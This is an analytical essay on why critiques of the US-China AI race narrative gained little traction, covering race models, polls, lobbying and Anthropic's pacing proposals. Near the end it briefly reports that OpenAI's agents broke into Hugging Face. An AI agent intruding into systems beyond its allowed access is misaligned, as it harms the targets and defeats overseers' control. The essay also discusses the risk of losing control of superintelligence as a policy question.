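If the United States built AGI first, it could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale or ask the United Nations to approve air strikes on them. It could sell or license its AGI to Beijing. Or it could do nothing and enjoy economic growth of 10% or more until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern doubted that a real government would carry out any plan drastic enough to work. He compared such plans to the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of bombing the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal, which might have preserved the American monopoly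 but was never going to happen. Asking the AGIs for advice would not help if they suggested the same options.

Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis in 2025, found that race advocates mostly advise America to reach AGI first and go no further, though Amodei is a partial exception. He also doubted that being much stronger would be enough. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to install or protect the governments it wanted. If a race gave America a large but not decisive advantage, both countries might end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, worse off than before.

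Those wars are an imperfect comparison, because America was trying to reshape whole societies. Making China give up one kind of research would be a smaller task, but China is a far stronger opponent.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner argue that America would use its lead to bargain with China. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. Washington would have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and Beijing would have to refrain from attacking before either happened. The offer of American technology may not be very tempting either, since Beijing is reluctant to depend on it.

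Gwern's figure of a year or two is also generous, since American models are only three to eight months ahead. Aschenbrenner could reply that a few months would be enough if AGIs did a decade of research in a year. His whole answer therefore depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and researchers would have the least time then to check that they were still in control.

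### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner had a better reply to the argument that racing is dangerous. He wrote that a healthy lead gives a country "the ability to 'cash in' parts of the lead" and spend extra time on alignment at the critical moment. A country that is only just ahead cannot do that without risking its lead.

The equations partly support him. In the version of the model in which everyone knows everyone's capability, Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. A longer lead increases safety, but greater enmity reduces it. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 20% if e is 0.5 and 60% if e is 1. An advocate who uses fear of China to win support for a longer lead may therefore raise enmity enough to cancel out the added safety.

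A leader that slows down also risks letting a less careful laggard win. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for a situation in which the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, gave up some of its lead to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, and their median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three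 days.

Anthropic had one of the strongest models in the world, and it slowed down before a disaster forced it to. This is evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim that a leader will sometimes choose safety over speed. Amodei made the decision, though he had called for scaling quickly two years earlier.

But if a six-week delay postpones the danger by only two or three days, it gives the world little extra time. Anthropic's staff may still get six weeks of useful work done, and better protection for its models would be valuable whatever other companies do. Six weeks would do little for problems that take years to solve. The estimate also weakens the usual objection to such pauses, since two or three days is a tiny part of even a three-month lead over China.

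Anthropic was using up its own lead over other American companies, which did not have to stop. A pause binding all American AI companies would be closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind, but it needs a government that wants to use the US lead this way. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

Racing may also leave developers less able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's comparison between the most capable AI a developer has built and the most capable AI it can handle safely. The developer has to hold back when the first is about to overtake the second. Much safety research consists of tests that show when this is happening, but they are of little use if competition means nobody will act on the results.

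Race advocates reply that slowing AI development would also slow safety research, which needs advanced AI systems both to study and to use as research assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but point out that faster progress leaves less time at every stage. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. AI assistants could make up for some of that time if a company in a race assigned enough of them to safety, but they could do less to speed up legislation or a treaty with China.

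### Is authoritarian rule the greater danger?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner could accept much of this and still want to race, because they fear that an authoritarian government could use superintelligence to stay in power forever. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, given how well such a system could coerce and manipulate people. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought this was the real disagreement. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism nearer to 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Amodei may not hold these views, but someone who did could agree with Tegmark about most of the technical problems and still choose the entente.

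Katzke and Futerman concede the logic of this position. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which the US government considers equally bad whether or not China can control it. A government that cares only about national survival will take the 10% risk, even though it also risks the lives of everyone in other countries.

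People have disagreed about such gambles before. When scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". During the Cold War, some Americans said they would be "better dead than Red". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that this latter attitude could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

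Winning would not necessarily protect democracy either. Superintelligence that could overpower foreign armies would give whoever controlled it, whether a company, an official or the head of a secret project, the same power at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup far more likely and that democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people to survive. A race worsens the problem because it encourages secrecy and leaves little time to design checks on their power.

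This reduces the advantage of an American victory but doesn't remove it. Someone could reasonably think that democracy would have a better chance with American courts, elections and newspapers than under the Chinese Communist Party. But both outcomes are uncertain, so the comparison should not be treated as one between freedom and tyranny.

Fear of Chinese rule may be justified and still lead both countries into disaster. In the simplest version of the 2013 model, the chance of disaster was 50% when competitors considered a rival's victory as bad as losing control (e = 1). The 20% in Katzke and Futerman's example also depends partly on what the United States does. If it held back without any agreement, the figure might rise, because China could proceed without American competition. An agreement with reliable inspections might bring the figure below 10%, which would give a government that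 cared only about national survival a reason to hold back.

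## Why did the critiques gain so little traction?

Some critics reached the people they needed to persuade. When Ding testified to the Commission in February 2023, he advised it to "keep calm and avoid overhyping" China's abilities in science and technology. He pointed out that the word "innovation" appeared 146 times in its latest annual report and "diffusion" only twice. He also wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, because he thought Washington needed more balanced comparisons of the two countries. He said that sometimes "the status quo is a defensible policy option". The Commission still recommended an AGI Manhattan Project twenty-one months later.

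The White House was no more receptive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published two days before DeepSeek released R1, paraphrases senior Biden officials as saying privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI and that nothing else mattered. That must be an exaggeration, since Biden had also ordered developers to report their safety tests. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, told the same columnists that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, but Sullivan hoped to cooperate with China and beat it at the same time.

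The argument came up in California over SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people would use them. The warning about China therefore failed to persuade most legislators, and it is hard to say how much it mattered to Newsom. A year later California enacted the milder SB 53.

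The critics' successes before R1 were mostly invitations to speak. In October 2024 the research institute Chatham House and Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, gathered more than 50 senior policy figures in London and Washington to question the usual framing of competition with China. Aspen Digital's report on those meetings, *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China*, came out on 6 February 2025, 17 days after R1's release.

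### Did the public want a race?

Polls give little support to the idea that politicians ignored the critics because voters wanted to win a race. TIME reported on a June 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned pollster, asked about limits on rapid development the same year. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports results from an Axios Harris poll. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt.

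| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 (TIME) | Use the US lead to enforce safety limits on every country: 50% | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | Limit rapid development: 66% | Allow rapid development: 19% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 (Axios) | Go slowly and get it right first time: 77% | Go quickly and accept mistakes: 23% |
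| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Put speed first, with fewer rules: 9% |

The first result deserves some suspicion, because an advocacy group can get the answer it wants through its wording. But Schmidt had spent years warning that America could fall behind, and the poll his think tank co-sponsored had the most lopsided result of the four.

Mentioning China doesn't reverse the pattern. America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of Chinese leadership softened support for restrictions, but only a minority still favored rapid development. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

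Americans care which country leads in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten, and 37% gave it a ten. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% call it extremely or very important. It also finds that Americans are three times as likely to think China is ahead in developing AI as to think the United States is. Those who think China is ahead are wrong, and their mistake would presumably make them keener to race.

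Most people seem to want the United States both to lead and to be careful. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute (2025), with results dated two days after R1's release, 45% chose export controls and security requirements as the way to keep the country's lead, while 25% preferred subsidies and less regulation. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers. These figures suggest that people would rather slow China down than remove safety rules at home.

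These poll results don't show that the critics had persuaded the public, since few respondents can have read the critiques. They also don't show that voters felt strongly. Someone may tell a pollster they prefer caution and still never vote on the issue, so politicians could ignore that preference with little risk of losing votes.

If voters were not demanding a race, the critics must have failed mostly because of conditions in Washington and among the critics themselves. The best-supported explanation is that both parties already agreed about China. The next is that officials habitually plan for the worst, followed by corporate lobbying, which is very well documented but whose effect before 2025 is hard to measure. Divisions among critics and safety researchers probably mattered less. The critics' lack of access to officials and the timing of DeepSeek's R1 release explain the least about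 2023 and 2024.

### A cause both parties shared

Rivalry with China was one of the few subjects Democrats and Republicans agreed on. Abiri quotes Biden's farewell address of January 2025, in which he said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". A few weeks later another edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called the need to stay ahead of China in AI "the rare belief" that Trump and Biden shared.

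Many senators also saw American AI companies as representatives of the country. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, calls this assumption "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. A senator who believes this would see a rule that restrains OpenAI as a restraint on the United States.

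Politicians could agree with the consensus without having an opinion about AGI, but those who questioned it could easily seem to be defending the Chinese government. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

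This explanation fits both administrations, even though they had different donors and opposite views on regulation. It doesn't explain which policies each one adopted. Biden restricted chip sales and asked developers for safety reports, and Trump loosened both policies while still promising to beat China.

The race narrative survived even though several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology instead of China's. Lovely and others had worked hard to show that Beijing was not racing to AGI. The new administration could agree with them about AGI and still race China for customers, which suggests that many politicians had always cared mainly about the rivalry.

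### Planning for the worst

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI programme, wanted Americans to assume that China might surprise them at any time. An official who thinks this way can support such a programme without proof that China is racing, as long as there is a reasonable chance that it is.

Suppose an official would get 1 unit of blame for preparing for a race that never comes, and 10 for being caught unprepared. To minimize expected blame, the official should prepare whenever the chance of a race is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Even a critic who persuaded the official to lower their estimate from 50% to 33%, as in the earlier illustration about the Commission's report, would not have changed the decision.

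The calculation assumes that American preparations do not make a Chinese effort more likely, an assumption that Werner and Futerman disputed. It also leaves out the danger of the technology, so Kuiken was planning for the worst from China but not from AI. When Axios asked him about people losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, though he granted that there were risks to confront "along the way".

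Kuiken's answer also shows why uncertainty alone is not a sufficient explanation. Experts were just as uncertain about whether anyone could control superintelligence, so a cautious official could have treated loss of control as the worst case instead. Washington had worried about China for years and had agencies, budgets and a Commission to deal with it, but had only begun to think about losing control of AI. The evidence for this explanation is direct but comes from only a few people.

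### Companies and their money

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, makes the most detailed case that business interests spread the race narrative. Transformer based its history on this paper. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Companies cited competition with China when they lobbied the US government. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and in the same period Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and at least once in every proposal. It cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training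 data.

Companies also paid to reach voters. In 2025 the American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Some people from the industry went into government. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's leading AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale.

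It is harder to show that the money changed policy. The advertisements and the political fund came after R1, so they cannot explain why officials ignored the critics in 2023. A separate study of "narrative capture" could not prove that corporate influence caused citizens to lose power (University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*).

The companies also wanted incompatible policies. Anthropic supported tighter export controls because of China, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America would win by sharing its technology with the world. Washington couldn't satisfy both, so lobbying is a better explanation for the widespread talk of a race than for the government's response to it.

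The clearest case of lobbying came in May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its skill at finding software flaws, and the White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the draft about as mild as a serious response could be.

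On 21 May, about three hours before the signing ceremony, Trump called it off. Some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become compulsory in practice and slow American companies (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

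China may have been more of a public justification for the delay than the real reason. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The industry was divided here too, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the testing scheme.

The lobbyists' victory was also brief, as Trump signed the order on 2 June. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, calls the signed version scaled back, whereas Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, finds it nearly identical to the leaked draft. Both descriptions are fair, because the text hardly changed but the testing period fell to 30 days (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The phone calls delayed a voluntary scheme by 12 days and shortened its testing period by two-thirds,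 which is real influence but less than the headlines in May suggested.

A speaker's financial interest in a claim makes their word weaker evidence for it, because they would probably say the same thing either way, but it does not make the claim false. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a defence contractor would warn of a Chinese race if one existed, and a 90% chance if it did not. Someone who thought a race as likely as not should move only from 50% to about 51% on hearing the warning, but has no reason to go below 50%.

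The same test of funding applies to the critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND and Toner's centre at Georgetown, two of the institutions that Transformer says shaped Biden's China strategy. Dismissing every claim with a funder behind it would rule out most of the writing on both sides.

### Critics without a common demand

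Open Philanthropy's grants reflect a division among people worried about AI safety. One of their early ideas was compute governance, which means controlling dangerous AI by controlling the chips it needs. The Cairo Review traces the idea to safety researchers who wanted to prevent anyone from misusing AI, and says the focus narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022. According to Transformer, the people behind Biden's chip rules included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford.

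People concerned about safety had a good deal of influence on the Biden administration, but not the kind Grace or Tegmark wanted. The safety researchers with the best access supported holding China back, and Amodei wanted democracies to win. An official who asked people in the field for advice could have come away more convinced that there was a race. This influence explains Biden's export controls well, but not the campaign for deregulation, which many of the same researchers opposed.

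Other critics thought the safety researchers were part of the problem. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". It said that warnings about existential risk make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race. It also doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, which is harder to defend after the progress of 2026. Readers of both critiques got conflicting messages, since Grace warned that AI might be too powerful to control and AI Now said that companies were exaggerating its power.

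The critics' recommendations were just as scattered. Ding wanted support for community colleges, Katzke and Futerman wanted a treaty against superintelligence, and The Cairo Review's essay opposed the chip controls that Drexel and Kelley favoured. A sympathetic member of Congress could not have voted for all of these, whereas SB 1047's opponents needed only a veto.

Race advocates disagreed with one another at least as much as the critics did. Andreessen wanted fewer rules, while Aschenbrenner wanted locked-down labs and a government project. Their disagreements did them less harm because they all agreed that there was a race, and every company that cited China to ask for something different repeated that claim. The critics shared no such premise, since one could accept Ding's view of Chinese industry and reject everything Tegmark said about AGI.

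The critics' choice of outlets may have made this worse. Futerman published his reply to Aschenbrenner on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Werner wrote for a small magazine. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed many of the objections for an academic journal, whereas Altman wrote for The Washington Post. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) examined 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. It found that four metaphors dominated, one of which combined a journey with a race, and concluded that industry "is deliberate" and advocates "are not."

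Stone's study suggests that campaigners chose their words badly, but it cannot show that better words would have changed a policy. Ding's experience suggests that access was not the main problem. He testified to the Commission in 2019 and 2023 and also spoke to the Senate intelligence committee. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote for a magazine that many foreign-policy officials read. These officials had the chance to hear the argument but acted on other considerations.

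### Did R1 arrive too soon?

R1 badly hurt the critics politically. Trump's supporters used it to justify fewer rules, and supporters of export controls welcomed it too. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" for an administration considering tighter controls. Chatham House and Aspen Digital had bad luck with their October 2024 meetings, because Washington was talking about DeepSeek by the time their report appeared.

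R1 helps to explain why the critics struggled in 2025, but not why they had gained so little traction before then. Toner, Xiao and Ding had published their essay more than a year and a half before R1 was released, which was plenty of time for an argument to spread. Newsom's veto, the Commission's recommendation and the Biden officials' private remarks also came before R1. Opinion about Chinese AI was already shifting as well. On 17 January 2025, Axios' *AI+* (2025) reported that Chinese developers' models performed just short of the best American ones at far lower cost.

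Arbel and Tokson draw a different lesson from R1 than politicians did. They see DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1 as a sign that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. They add that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models on the answers. Race advocates can reply that this is a reason for better security. Still, unlike the claim that China was years behind, Arbel and Tokson's version of the critique becomes stronger when a Chinese company does well.

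### A partial hearing since 2025

The critiques now get much more attention from scholars and think tanks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race began as "a fiction", and Rendall and colleagues cite him, Grace and the Cairo Review essay. In June 2026 Brookings released a podcast titled *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* Six days later a Cambridge research project published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), a collection of essays against the idea of a zero-sum arms race.

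This is much less evident in the administration's language. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Their article appeared on 19 May 2026, two days before Trump postponed the order on testing. Washington has relaxed some export controls, as The Cairo Review's essay called for, but Phenomenal World attributes the weakening consensus largely to American companies that wanted to sell more abroad.

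Support for safety rules has grown among people who mostly hadn't read the critics. In the week of the postponed order, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones (Kahn). Bannon's allies distrusted Silicon Valley, and many Republican voters worried about their jobs and children. Both groups could support the same rules as Toner, Xiao and Ding without having an opinion about Chinese AI.

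The biggest change came in September 2026, when Amodei, one of the race's best-known advocates, asked developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Four months earlier, Musk had helped persuade Trump to postpone a voluntary testing scheme.

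Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. These events inside AI companies, rather than Grace and Tegmark's essays or new evidence about China, led him to accept much of what the two had said about speed.

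Amodei also kept the part of the narrative about China, wanting extra time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that America could not simply stop while China continued, but complained that Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which abilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long. Critics had been asking much the same questions since 2023.

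Karpf had a different doubt: he did not think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. When Amodei made the proposal, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection again appeals to the speaker's interests, this time to question a call for caution. It is a good reason to want outside evaluators with real powers, but it has no bearing on whether AI is advancing too fast.

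Opponents of the plan again invoked the race with China. Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) agreed. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China was also hostile to the idea, calling it a "Cold War tactic". Amodei had spent two years arguing that democracies should get ahead and isolate their adversaries, so Chinese officials had some reason to suspect that a slowdown designed to preserve America's lead served the same purpose.
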